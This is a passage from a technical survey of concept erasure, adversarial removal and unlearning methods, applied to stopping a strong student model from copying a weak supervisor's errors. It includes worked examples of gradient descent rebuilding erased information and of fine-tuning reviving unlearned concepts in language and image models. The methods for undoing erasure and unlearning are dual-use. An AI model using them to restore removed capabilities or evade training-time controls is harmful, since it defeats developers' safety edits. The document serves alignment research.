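Akbari and colleagues report that their method has better task performance than the baselines at every level of erasure. It also loses less of it on representations from more capable models, which separate concepts better, so erasure would reduce a strong student's performance less. They also found that nonlinear probes could still partly recover the concept after erasure by two competing methods that retrain the language model itself.

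d_model, a group that has AI agents do interpretability research, claims in an announcement that these agents invented erasers that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes "while keeping edits just as surgical", but it gives no accuracy figures. One reader tried related edits on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences. After an edit to the averages, removing information about the shape of the classes still lowered the likelihood of the correct residue by 2%. This suggests that models can use information a linear eraser leaves behind, but it doesn't test the agents' erasers.

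The evidence for these newer methods comes from the people who built them. The older results have had more scrutiny, but less of it is independent than it seems, because Shauli Ravfogel co-wrote the INLP, LEACE and log-linear guardedness papers. LEACE's linear guarantee is proved mathematically, so it doesn't depend on experiments.

A perfect nonlinear eraser of S would also limit the student to the earlier maximum of 700 correct answers out of 1,000, because the upper layers could no longer recover anything the eraser removed. A developer who wants a stronger eraser therefore has even more reason to apply it only among questions with the same true answer.

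### When erasing the concept deletes the task

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), a separate team, make the most serious criticism of these methods in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They argue that a probe for a concept also uses task features that correlate with the concept, so removing what the probe uses hurts performance on the task. They prove this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough to predict it with perfect accuracy.

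Take a representation whose first coordinate holds the task and whose second holds the concept:

| Concept | Original point | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| yes | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| no | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| no | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |

The second coordinate alone always identifies the concept, and a probe that uses only that coordinate has a margin of 1, the distance from its boundary to the nearest points. A probe that adds the two coordinates has a margin of 1.41, so training that maximizes the margin produces this probe instead, and INLP projects out its direction. The projection makes the first and third points identical, even though they had opposite task values.

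Kumar and colleagues tested erasure on classifiers that didn't use the concept, which it should leave unchanged. They trained these "clean" classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept. The data included MultiNLI, two sets of tweets, and a synthetic set in which the concept was sentence length. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words.

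With the task classifier frozen, enough rounds of INLP reduced its accuracy on the synthetic data to chance (50%) at every level of correlation between task and concept. The drop took fewer rounds when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, accuracy also fell to chance unless the correlation was zero. On the tweets, it fell below 60% whenever there was any correlation.

Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. When concept and task matched on 80% of the synthetic examples, accuracy began to drop at iteration 27. By then, changing the length of a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points. INLP had made the classifier depend on a concept it hadn't used before. In the same way, an edit meant to stop a student from following its supervisor could make a truthful student start to do so.

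LEACE avoids part of this criticism because it doesn't rely on a trained probe. In the table, it leaves the first coordinate unchanged, but the task and the concept are uncorrelated overall in that example. When they are correlated, any linear eraser has to alter the task information too. LEACE did so in the earlier two-coordinate example, where it shifted the truth coordinate by 0.3.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the representations' covariance with the task label. They report that it outperforms earlier linear erasers on the biographies and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes in language.

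They also prove, however, that a linear classifier retrained without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after LEACE, SAL or SPLINCE, because all three delete the same directions and differ only in how they arrange what is left. In the two-coordinate example, all the points lie on one line after either LEACE or SPLINCE, and the questions that the supervisor got wrong are four times as far from the center as the others. Compared with LEACE, SPLINCE only tilts and stretches that line. The guarantee itself therefore causes the retrained classifier to lose linear information, and a better linear eraser can't reduce that loss. SPLINCE can help when the final layer stays frozen or when retraining uses regularization.

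If the erased property is S, retraining a student's final layer on weak labels fails after SPLINCE, as it does after INLP, so the developer would have to retrain it on true answers.

A more recent method, from *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026), trains a transformation of the representation to reduce the overlap between the concept and the task, then applies an existing eraser. Pont and Garth report that this raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst, by an average of 21.89 points at similar levels of leakage. For a student, the worst group would usually be the questions that the supervisor got wrong, so worst-group accuracy is the right measure to improve. The method needs labels for both the concept and the task, which for a student means a trusted set.

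Kumar and colleagues recommend two checks that apply directly to students. The first is to run the eraser on a clean model and confirm that the model stays clean. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the student on trusted answers, erase S from it, and count how many answers change to the supervisor's. The second is a spuriousness score, which compares the model's accuracy with a clean model's on examples where concept and task disagree. If a student is right on 60% of the supervisor's errors and a clean model is right on 90%, the score is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or 0.33.

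### What it would cost to erase a supervisor's answer

Erasing a supervisor's answer should reduce accuracy by more than the two points lost when LEACE erased gender on the biographies, because a useful supervisor's answer is more closely related to the truth than gender is to most professions.

Pont and Garth's measure of interference, the share of one concept's predictability that disappears when LEACE erases another, gives a rough idea of how much more. If predictability is measured by squared error and the representation holds the truth and the supervisor's answer exactly, as in the two-coordinate example, this share equals the squared correlation between the truth and the supervisor's answer. It is 36% for a supervisor who is right 80% of the time and 81% for one who is right 95% of the time. A threshold still separates true yeses from true noes after the edit in that noiseless example,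 but in a real representation, where the two groups overlap, a smaller separation means more wrong answers.

In an experiment close to this case, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones and varied how strongly the writer's race, inferred from dialect, correlated with sentiment. They then applied INLP to race and retrained the last layer. The gap is the difference between the two racial groups of writers in how often the classifier recognized a given sentiment.

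| Race matches sentiment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

In the last row, race agrees with sentiment as often as the supervisor agrees with the truth in the running example. Erasing race lowered accuracy by 17 points, to 67%, compared with a one-point drop when race and sentiment were unrelated. Some of that loss is harmless, because the original classifier was probably using race as a shortcut. But 67% is well below the 76% that the same type of classifier reached when there was no shortcut to use.

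If the test tweets had the same mix as the training tweets, and the gap was the same for both sentiments, we can also use the last row to estimate how accuracy changed on each kind of tweet. On tweets where race and sentiment disagreed, which correspond to the supervisor's errors, accuracy rose from about 48% to 55%. On the rest, which were easier, it fell from about 93% to 70%, and this fall accounts for most of the narrowing of the gap.

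These runs already trained each probe within a single sentiment class, so conditioning on the true label didn't prevent the loss. INLP may have caused part of the loss, since it removes one direction after another. Task-conditional LEACE removes at most two directions and might cause a smaller loss on the same tweets.

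## Experiments with an adversary inside training

Training a student against an adversary could, in principle, keep it from learning its supervisor's errors at all. In most of the experiments that checked, however, a good part of the information stayed in the representation even though the adversary failed to find it.

### A fresh probe reads what the adversary missed

Elazar and Goldberg trained small networks, each on about 160,000 tweets. One task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, using labels based on emojis that the researchers had removed from the text. The other was to tell whether a tweet had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the writer's race (inferred from dialect), gender and age. The encoder was a one-layer LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, and the task head and the adversary each had one hidden layer. The data were balanced, so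 a blind guess at the attribute was right 50% of the time, and knowing the attribute did not help with the task.

The fresh probes that they trained on the frozen encoders gave these results:

| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy without adversary | Probe accuracy with adversary | Task accuracy without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
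| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

In all four cases the adversary's final accuracy was within about four points of 50%, so by that measure almost none of the information was left. Measured by the probe's accuracy above chance, training had removed 59% of the race information in the first row but only 16% of the gender information in the third.

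These figures are lower bounds, because a larger probe, or the upper layers of a capable student, might read more.

### How information gets past an adversary of the same size

The adversary's size can't explain the difference, since the probe had the same architecture, but timing might. Suppose two features of the representation each reveal the writer's race, and the adversary currently relies on the first. The reversed gradient then weakens the first feature and barely affects the second. Once the adversary has learned to use the second, the gradient no longer suppresses the first, which can return. The adversary stays near chance, although one feature or the other is always readable. A probe trained on the frozen encoder has time to find it.

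This is probably not the whole explanation. Elazar and Goldberg tried reinitializing the adversary every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and also tried training it for a while before its gradient reached the encoder. Neither worked better than the other methods they tried. The encoder had not fully removed the attributes even from the tweets it trained on, since probes fitted to those tweets still predicted the attributes with 58% to 64% accuracy. On new tweets, the probe for race in the sentiment task reached 59.7%, compared with 56.0% on the original test set.

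Rare words were part of the problem. Tweets whose author's race the probes consistently identified contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes did no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words received too few updates during training for the adversary to affect them much. A student's adversary would have the same difficulty with rare kinds of supervisor error, which may appear only a few times in a trusted set.

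### Larger adversaries, higher weights and ensembles

Elazar and Goldberg then strengthened the adversary in three ways. The table gives the fresh probe's accuracy, with a selection of their settings:

| Adversary | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard (300 hidden units, λ = 1) | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| 5,000 hidden units | 56.2% | 55.6% | 60.2% |
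| λ = 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Five adversaries at once | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

The larger adversary helped with gender, made no difference for race, and left age slightly more readable than it was with no adversary. The ensemble of five was the only one of these changes that helped in every column. This fits the two-feature account, since adversaries that start from different random weights can rely on different features. But with five adversaries the model's task head stayed at chance for the first five epochs, and with ten the model never learned the task. Combining larger adversaries, higher weights and ensembles brought no further gain.

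Another set of runs is closer to weak supervision. Here race matched sentiment on 80% of the training tweets, as the supervisor's answer matches the truth in the running example. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the probe on balanced tweets, so it measured race information beyond what sentiment reveals, much like a probe for S among questions with the same true answer. The probe's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with the standard adversary and 58.6% with five adversaries. Every larger adversary did worse than the standard one, leaving probe accuracy at 64% to 69%. Task accuracy fell from 79.5% without an adversary to 71.5% with five. The adversaries didn't receive the sentiment label, so training against them partly worked against the task itself.

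All of these runs varied the adversary and kept the same small encoder. A test for a strong student would hold the adversary fixed and make the encoder more capable. The leaks already appear when the encoder and adversary are about equally matched, so they are unlikely to shrink with a stronger encoder.

### An adversary that receives only part of the input

Sometimes nobody has labeled the unwanted property. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*. In their task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In the Stanford dataset they used, hypotheses that contradict the premise often contain words such as "nobody" or "sleeping". A model that reads only the hypothesis gets about 69% right,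 compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer.

Their adversary predicts the task label from the encoded hypothesis alone. An adversary with the same target as the task head would normally conflict with the task, as an unconditional adversary on S does. This one doesn't have to, because the task head also receives the premise. The encoder can satisfy both objectives if the hypothesis vector is informative about the label only in combination with the premise vector.

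Training with the adversary lowered test accuracy only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%, but it also had little benefit. When Belinkov and colleagues froze the hypothesis encoder and trained a new classifier on it, the classifier did nearly as well as a model built to use only the hypothesis. Even with a randomly weighted encoder, a classifier reached 63% accuracy, because the pretrained word vectors already carried the shortcut and training never updated them.

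A second, harsher method replaced the premise with a random one in some training pairs and reversed the gradient into the hypothesis encoder, which penalizes the network for getting the label right without a useful premise. At high settings, the new classifier did worse on this encoder than on the random one, so more of the shortcut was gone. In one configuration, predictions of "contradiction" became 43% to 88% less likely for the ten most indicative words, but test accuracy fell to 78.3%. On a harder subset, which other researchers had filtered to exclude examples with the shortcut, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%. A model that had only stopped using the shortcut should have kept its accuracy on this subset. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the subset may still contain shortcuts or that the encoder may have lost information in general. They think their analysis of individual words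 is evidence against the second explanation.

This design is attractive for training a student because it needs no trusted set. If raters reward confident-sounding replies, a developer could train an adversary to predict the weak label from the reply without the question. But the developer has to know which part of the input shouldn't be enough to predict the label, and a reply on its own often does show whether it is any good. The random encoder result also suggests a problem for strong students. A pretrained language model starts with much richer features than word vectors, so those features would contain far more of the shortcut before the adversary's first update.

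### When the training labels themselves are biased

The experiments so far treated the task labels as correct. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels and kept the originals for scoring, so their study is one of the closest available analogues to a weak supervisor. A segmentation network learns from masks drawn by annotators and marks which pixels of an image belong to an object. The researchers took 30,000 photographs of faces, left the men's masks intact, and shrank the masks for a chosen share of the women.

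The adversary was trained with gradient reversal to predict the pictured person's gender from the encoder's features. The table gives results with half of the women's masks shrunk. IoU (intersection over union) is the area that the predicted and reference masks share, divided by the area that either covers. The gap is the men's IoU minus the women's, in percentage points.

| Training method | Average IoU, clean masks | Gap, clean masks | Gap, biased masks |
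|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| Adversary on gender | 92.4% | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 93.0% | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| Gender as an input | 96.7% | 0.5 | 12.0 |

The adversary made things slightly worse. With all of the women's masks shrunk, it made no difference. (The gap on Dice, a similar overlap measure, was 12.2 points with or without it.)

A network that couldn't tell men from women should have done better than this in the first case. Women were 63% of the training pictures, so only about a third of all masks were wrong, and the best single rule for everyone was the correct one. The adversary may again have failed to remove enough information about the group. In the second case, removing it all would not have helped, because hiding the group doesn't show the network which labels are right. With 63% of the masks shrunk, the best single rule is to shrink everyone's,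 which closes the gap by making the men's masks wrong too.

Biased labels also make the adversary's task harder. Parikh and colleagues found that, in ordinarily trained networks, the distance between the average representations of men and women rose from 7.5 with clean labels to 19.0 when all the women's masks were shrunk. The bias had made gender more useful for predicting the labels, so the encoder represented it more strongly. Similarly, if a supervisor errs on a recognizable kind of question, representing that kind of question more strongly helps the student predict the supervisor's labels.

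The adversary looked better on microscope images of cells, where the bias came from two real annotation styles and a color tint marked the group. It narrowed the IoU gap from 4.4 to 3.7 points, although the Dice gap rose slightly, from 2.06 to 2.12. Removing the tint discarded no useful information because it had nothing to do with the cells' true outlines, but features that mislead a supervisor are rarely so irrelevant to the task.

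The method that worked gave the network each person's gender during training instead of hiding it, so that the network could learn the two annotation styles separately. It then set the input to "male" for everyone at test time. Similarly, one could mark each of a student's training labels as weak or trusted, then request trusted answers after training. This approach requires knowing which style is cleaner, and the student could still learn that the "trusted" mark means a question is easy.

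Simpler remedies did even better in a smaller comparison, which used 8,000 training images and one run per method. Ordinary training left a gap of 10.7 points, and adding gender as an input left 6.4. Training only on the men's pictures left 1.3, and fine-tuning on a small set of clean masks left 0.5. The paper gives the size of that set as 200 in one place and 1,000 in another. This result strengthens the earlier objection that a developer with a trusted set could simply fine-tune on it.

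In the last column of the table, which scores the methods against the biased masks, the successful method appears to have the largest gap of the four. A developer who chose between students by their agreement with held-out weak labels would therefore have rejected it.

### Hiding something about the person who gave the label

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) applies an adversary to preference data, in which users choose between two replies. Users have different objectives, which tend to correlate with what they ask. The experiment controls this correlation with a parameter ρ, the probability that a prompt's type matches the user's objective. At ρ = 1 they always match, as in HH-RLHF, the public human preference dataset the experiment builds on.

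The basic reward model takes the user's objective as an extra input. The adversarial version adds a domain-adversarial loss to regularize the representation. The aim is a model that still predicts choices well when a user with one objective writes the other type of prompt. This differs from removing a supervisor's mistakes, because neither objective is an error and predicting the choice requires knowing the user's objective.

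The parameter ρ is still useful for thinking about supervisors. In the earlier example, the doctor and the lawyer each label only questions from their own field, so ρ is 1. A developer can lower ρ by having each supervisor label some questions of every kind, which is probably easier than separating the labeler from the topic afterwards.

Removing one attribute can also make a network's predictions differ more by another. Raff and Sylvester trained networks on medical records of people with diabetes and measured how much the average prediction differed between groups. Without an adversary, the difference was 0.042 by race and 0.046 by gender. With an adversary on gender alone, the difference by race rose to 0.079, and with one on race alone, the difference by gender rose to 0.071. With adversaries on race and gender together, both differences fell below 0.004. A student that can no longer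 copy one kind of supervisor error may likewise copy more of the kinds that the adversary doesn't cover.

### What keeps training stable

Researchers disagree about how fragile the method is. Raff and Sylvester describe theirs as insensitive to its single parameter, λ, but one of their results suggests that the classifier may have collapsed to giving everyone the same answer, in which case changing λ further would have had no effect. On census data, it had a group difference of exactly 0, a perfect score for treating similar people alike, and an accuracy of 75.4%. A network that gave everyone the same answer would get the same two fairness scores and could get about the same accuracy, because about three-quarters of the people in that dataset fall in the same income class. Raff and Sylvester also kept whichever epoch had the smallest group difference, which favors such a network.

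*Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest account of a failure and a partial repair. The method was meant to let hospitals share encoded medical notes for training software that finds names, dates and other private details. One adversary had to decide whether an encoded sentence and a plain one were the same. In mismatched pairs, one private word had been swapped for one of its N nearest neighbors in meaning, so the encoding had to hide more as N grew.

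With ordinary gradient reversal, they trained the adversary for 20 more epochs on the frozen encoder, and its accuracy rose above 80%. They then switched to a procedure by Feutry and colleagues:

1. Train the encoder and the task head without an adversary.
2. Freeze the encoder and train the adversary.
3. Alternate, one epoch at a time, between training the two heads on a frozen encoder and training the encoder against frozen heads.

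In the encoder's turn, the penalty is |L_adv − L_random|, the distance between the adversary's loss and that of a blind guess. This removes the reward for raising the adversary's loss by flipping a sign. Ordinary reversal rewards the flip in the earlier example, which raised the adversary's loss from 0.11 to 2.30. Under the new penalty, the encoder is penalized 1.61 after the flip, because a blind guess has a loss of 0.69.

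For N up to 500, the adversary still performed at chance after 50 more epochs of training on the frozen encoder. At N = 1,000, training never stabilized, and the adversary always did better than chance. The F1 score on the task was 97.4% at N = 100, slightly below the 97.7% of a model with no privacy protection. Friedrich and colleagues also added learned random noise to the encoder, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the new schedule.

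Noise makes sense for records that leave the hospital, but it is less attractive inside a student, where it would also degrade the student's knowledge. The result still shows that an encoder and an adversary of similar size can reach a stable outcome, at least when the hidden property is narrow. Varying the representation from 50 to 300 dimensions did not affect the adversary's performance, but widening a vector is a poor way to test the effect of using a more capable model.

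### Reweighting examples instead of reversing gradients

*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) is meant to reduce a model's use of shortcuts without anyone having to label them. It avoids adversaries because they are hard to stabilize. Instead, it trains a second model to predict, from the main model's representation, whether the main model's output for an example will match the training label. When this is easy to predict, Orgad and Belinkov assume that the main model is using a shortcut, and they give the example less weight.

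On the sentiment and race data, this reduced the typical difference between groups in correct classifications from 0.267 to 0.240 in a BERT model. A version that received race labels reduced it to 0.124. Both lost less than two points of accuracy. On the occupation and gender data, the version without gender labels did not change this difference, but it improved some other measures.

The method could backfire under weak supervision because it assumes that the training labels are right. In the sentiment task, it reduced the weight of 94% of the examples where the main model matched the label, but only 22% of those where it didn't. At those rates, with a truthful student in the running example, the method would reduce the weight of 752 of the 800 correct labels and 44 of the 200 wrong ones. The supervisor would have mislabeled 156 of the 204 questions that kept most of their weight, and training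 would push the student toward copying those errors.

### Kernel penalties on the output

A kernel penalty replaces the adversary with a formula. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two groups of outputs by their pairwise similarity:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(r_1,r_1')} + \overline{k(r_0,r_0')} - 2\,\overline{k(r_1,r_0)}, \qquad k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs, the first within one group, the second within the other, and the third across the two. With this kernel, the result is zero only if both groups have the same distribution. It amounts to the best score that any adversary from one fixed family could reach, so no second network has to be trained to keep up with the student.

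For a student, the two groups would be trusted questions with the same true answer, split by what the supervisor said. On the questions in the running example whose true answer is yes, with σ = 1, the truthful student gives the same probability in both groups, so its penalty is 0. The copying student gives 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so its penalty is 0.79. The earlier student whose probability drops from 0.99 to 0.6 where the supervisor is wrong has a penalty of 0.15. Distance correlation could serve the same purpose, since it too is zero only when the two variables are independent. It compares how far apart pairs of examples are in one variable with how far apart they are in the other.

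Parikh and colleagues tried MMD on both the encoder's 512 features and the network's two output scores. Training was unstable with the features and steadier with the output scores, which they attribute mostly to the smaller number of dimensions. But applying MMD to the output scores did not change the Dice gap, which stayed at 3.1 points when half of the women's masks were shrunk and 12.2 points when all of them were.

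The reason may be that they compared men and women among pixels with the same training label, and that label was biased. In women's pictures, many of the pixels near the edge that were marked as background belonged to the face. A network that labeled these pixels correctly would give different outputs for the two groups and incur the penalty. Their equalized-odds penalty has the same flaw, so a student's penalty has to use trusted answers.

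The penalty is noisy when computed from trusted answers, because each batch contains few of the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor errs on 20% of questions, a batch of 32 trusted questions contains about three false yeses and three false noes, so the developer would have to collect errors deliberately or average over many batches. Like any penalty on outputs, this one works however the student encodes information internally. But it doesn't directly constrain the student's answers outside the trusted set, and a more capable student is better at telling trusted questions from the rest.

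## Experiments on continued fine-tuning: when erased information returns

The experiments on frozen representations ended once the eraser was applied. A weakly supervised student, however, keeps training on labels that contain the supervisor's errors, and predicting those errors lowers its loss. Belrose and colleagues left open whether gradient descent would circumvent concept scrubbing, their layer-by-layer eraser. A small example shows how it could.

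### How training gets around a fixed eraser

The true answer Y and the supervisor's answer S are each 1 for yes and −1 for no. The student's representation has two coordinates. The first is S, and the second is aY + bS, where training sets the weights a and b. An eraser deletes the first coordinate, and the student outputs the second. At the start, a = 1 and b = 0, so the output equals Y and the student answers every question correctly.

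The weak labels still send a gradient through the eraser to the second coordinate. The layers below already compute S for the first coordinate, so they only have to copy it across. With a supervisor who is right 80% of the time and squared error as the loss, the student minimizes

$$a^2 + (1-b)^2 - 1.2\,a(1-b)$$

From this starting point, gradient descent lowers a and raises b by equal amounts. At a learning rate of 0.25, each step multiplies both a and 1 − b by 0.8.

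| Step | Weight on truth (a) | Weight on S (b) | Output on a true yes that the supervisor labeled no | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.59 | −0.18 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.89 | −0.79 | 0.01 |

From the fourth step on, the student copies all of the supervisor's errors. The eraser correctly deletes the first coordinate every time. That was the only direction carrying S at the start, but training created another, which the eraser doesn't remove.

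### Four schedules for the same eraser

A developer can choose when to erase, and each choice leaves a different opening.

| Schedule | What happens while the student trains on weak labels | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Erase once, before training | No eraser is active | Training rebuilds S in the erased direction or in any other |
| Keep a fixed ablation throughout | The same directions stay blocked | S moves to a direction that the ablation doesn't cover |
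| Refit the eraser every few steps | The eraser follows S to new directions | S returns between fits, and the truth can fade |
| Erase only at the end | No eraser is active | The student may no longer represent the truth |

Suppose the developer tries to fix the problem by refitting the eraser after every step of the example, using trusted questions. The developer uses task-conditional LEACE because a plain eraser of S would leave the last layer nothing to learn from. The student's answers stay correct for the first four steps. But the gradient is computed with the eraser held fixed, and it keeps adding S to the second coordinate. After those four steps, the weight on truth has fallen from 1 to 0.10, while the weight on S has risen to 1.31. Real representations contain noise, so a truth signal this weak would be hard to recover.

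The developer could instead let the gradient pass through the fitting procedure, so that training accounts for how the eraser will respond. The output then depends only on a + 0.6b, and the student settles at 0.6Y, the hedged truthful answer. This removes the reward for adding S only when S is in a form that a linear eraser can detect. Fitting the eraser accurately at every step would also take a large number of trusted questions.

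In the example, erasing at the end works if training stops after ten steps. Task-conditional LEACE then turns the output into 0.64Y, which is always right. The weight on the truth, a, is only 0.11 at that point, but that is enough when there is no noise. If a had reached zero, the eraser could not have recovered the truth. In the "quirky" language models, the truth could often still be found in the middle layers, but those models had also been trained on correct labels.

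### Erasing once, then training further

Unlearning researchers have tested the first schedule most often. They remove a concept from a trained model, fine-tune the model again, and see whether the concept returns.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to read. Each has two layers and learns a logical formula made of clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true, or variables 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all true". A clause plays the part of a concept, and the first layer's weights show which neurons detect it. The team removed a clause in three ways:

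- Gradient ascent trains the network to do badly on the clause.
- The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy to do better on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.
- Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause.

They tuned each method so that the network no longer detected the clause but still detected the others. Then they retrained it for up to 60 epochs and counted the clause as recovered once the network detected it in 80% of the cases where it held. The table gives the median number of epochs to recovery.

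| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

The last column is surprising because the retraining data contained no example of the erased clause. The clause may have returned because gradient ascent and the task vector left its pattern of weights almost unchanged, with a cosine distance from the original of at most 0.02. The distilled network's distance was about 1, so its weights had essentially nothing in common with the old ones.

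Kodama and colleagues then tested whether retraining moves the weights back toward their old values or only makes them drift far enough to undo a shallow edit. For each neuron and clause, they calculated how much of the weight change during retraining lay along the same line as the change during erasure. The share was between 0.91 and 1.00 in every condition, whereas a random change would average about 0.42 for a clause of four variables. They conclude that retraining reverses the erasure.

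The result rules out random drift, but the high values are weaker evidence for reversal than they appear. The measure ignores sign, so a move further away from the old weights would score just as high. The variables in a clause also play identical roles, so almost any training would tend to raise or lower their weights together, which alone could produce a share near 1. Clauses that were never erased gave nearly the same values.

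Language models have another place from which a concept can return. Before the first layer runs, the model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called its embedding, and most unlearning methods leave these vectors alone. In the two-coordinate example, the embeddings would be among the layers below the eraser. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, introduced EMBER, which edits them in three steps:

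1. Break down the embeddings of tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones into a small set of shared directions.
2. Keep the directions that occur mostly in tokens found only in the concept sentences, and have a language model check that those tokens fit the concept.
3. Subtract these directions from those tokens, which are at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

The researchers combined EMBER with methods that edit the layers above. RMU pushes the model's activations on text about the concept toward random vectors, CRISP trains the model to suppress features that respond to the concept, and SNMF, their own variant, deletes concept directions from the weights. For 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and World War II, they measured accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. They then fine-tuned the model on a few paragraphs about the concept and measured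 again. Before erasure, Gemma-2-2B scored 73% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 84%.

| Method | Gemma, erased | Gemma, relearned | Llama, erased | Llama, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43% | 56% | 23% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 30% | 47% | 22% | 47% |
| CRISP | 33% | 55% | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29% | 42% | 27% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 38% | 44% | 29% | 35% |

On Llama, RMU with and without EMBER gave nearly the same accuracy right after erasure (23% and 22%), but the two were 23 points apart after relearning. The model regained 77% of the lost accuracy after RMU alone, 40% after RMU with EMBER, and 11% after SNMF with EMBER. Testing only before relearning would miss this difference, so relearning speed can serve as a check on a student model.

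The direction of the edit matters as well as the choice of tokens. On Llama, adding random noise of matched size to the same embeddings left accuracy at 77%, compared with 46% for EMBER alone. But the edit also impairs the model's use of the tokens it changes. With the concept of Valentine's Day erased, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose but got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic movie.

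A supervisor's errors are harder to target than Harry Potter, because few words occur only in questions that the supervisor gets wrong. An eraser is easier to undo when the information needed to rebuild the concept survives below it, and this finding carries over to a supervisor's errors. For a student model, the question itself may provide that information.

In image models, a few hundred training steps can bring back an erased concept. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested two erasers on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes new attention weights with a formula, which makes it the more similar of the two to LEACE. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept. To bring concepts back, they either ran ESD's training in reverse for about 200 steps or used DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject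 from a few pictures, for 500 steps. The table shows how often an image classifier recognized the requested object, averaged over ten objects.

| Eraser | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Fine-tuning also restored five painters' styles. Erasing the styles with ESD lowered the average similarity between the pictures and a description of the style from 0.22 to 0.09, and reversed ESD returned it to 0.22. Restoring one object took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Neither eraser was clearly more resistant, since UCE resisted reversed ESD better and ESD resisted DreamBooth better.

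Liu and Zhang read this as proof that the concepts had been dormant. Their main experiments don't prove it, because they include no comparison with a model that never knew the concept. DreamBooth trains the model on pictures of the concept, and afterward the style similarity reached 0.67, three times the original model's score, so the fine-tuning clearly taught something new. The formula for reversed ESD also seems to take its training targets from the unerased model. Whether a pattern was remembered or relearned matters less for a student than it does in unlearning, because weak labels also supply fresh examples of the supervisor's errors, and a copied error does the same harm either way.

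Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also revive concepts erased from image models. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which proposes a defense, summarizes a study by George and colleagues (2025) in which fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content under every method they examined. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) measured the resurgence of ten celebrities erased with a method called MACE. Resurgence reached 12% after only 20 fine-tuning steps on 250 samples, and 16% after 1,000 steps on 50 samples. In another test, an erased car reappeared when the prompt was only for a photo of an airplane.

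### Keeping the ablation in place during training

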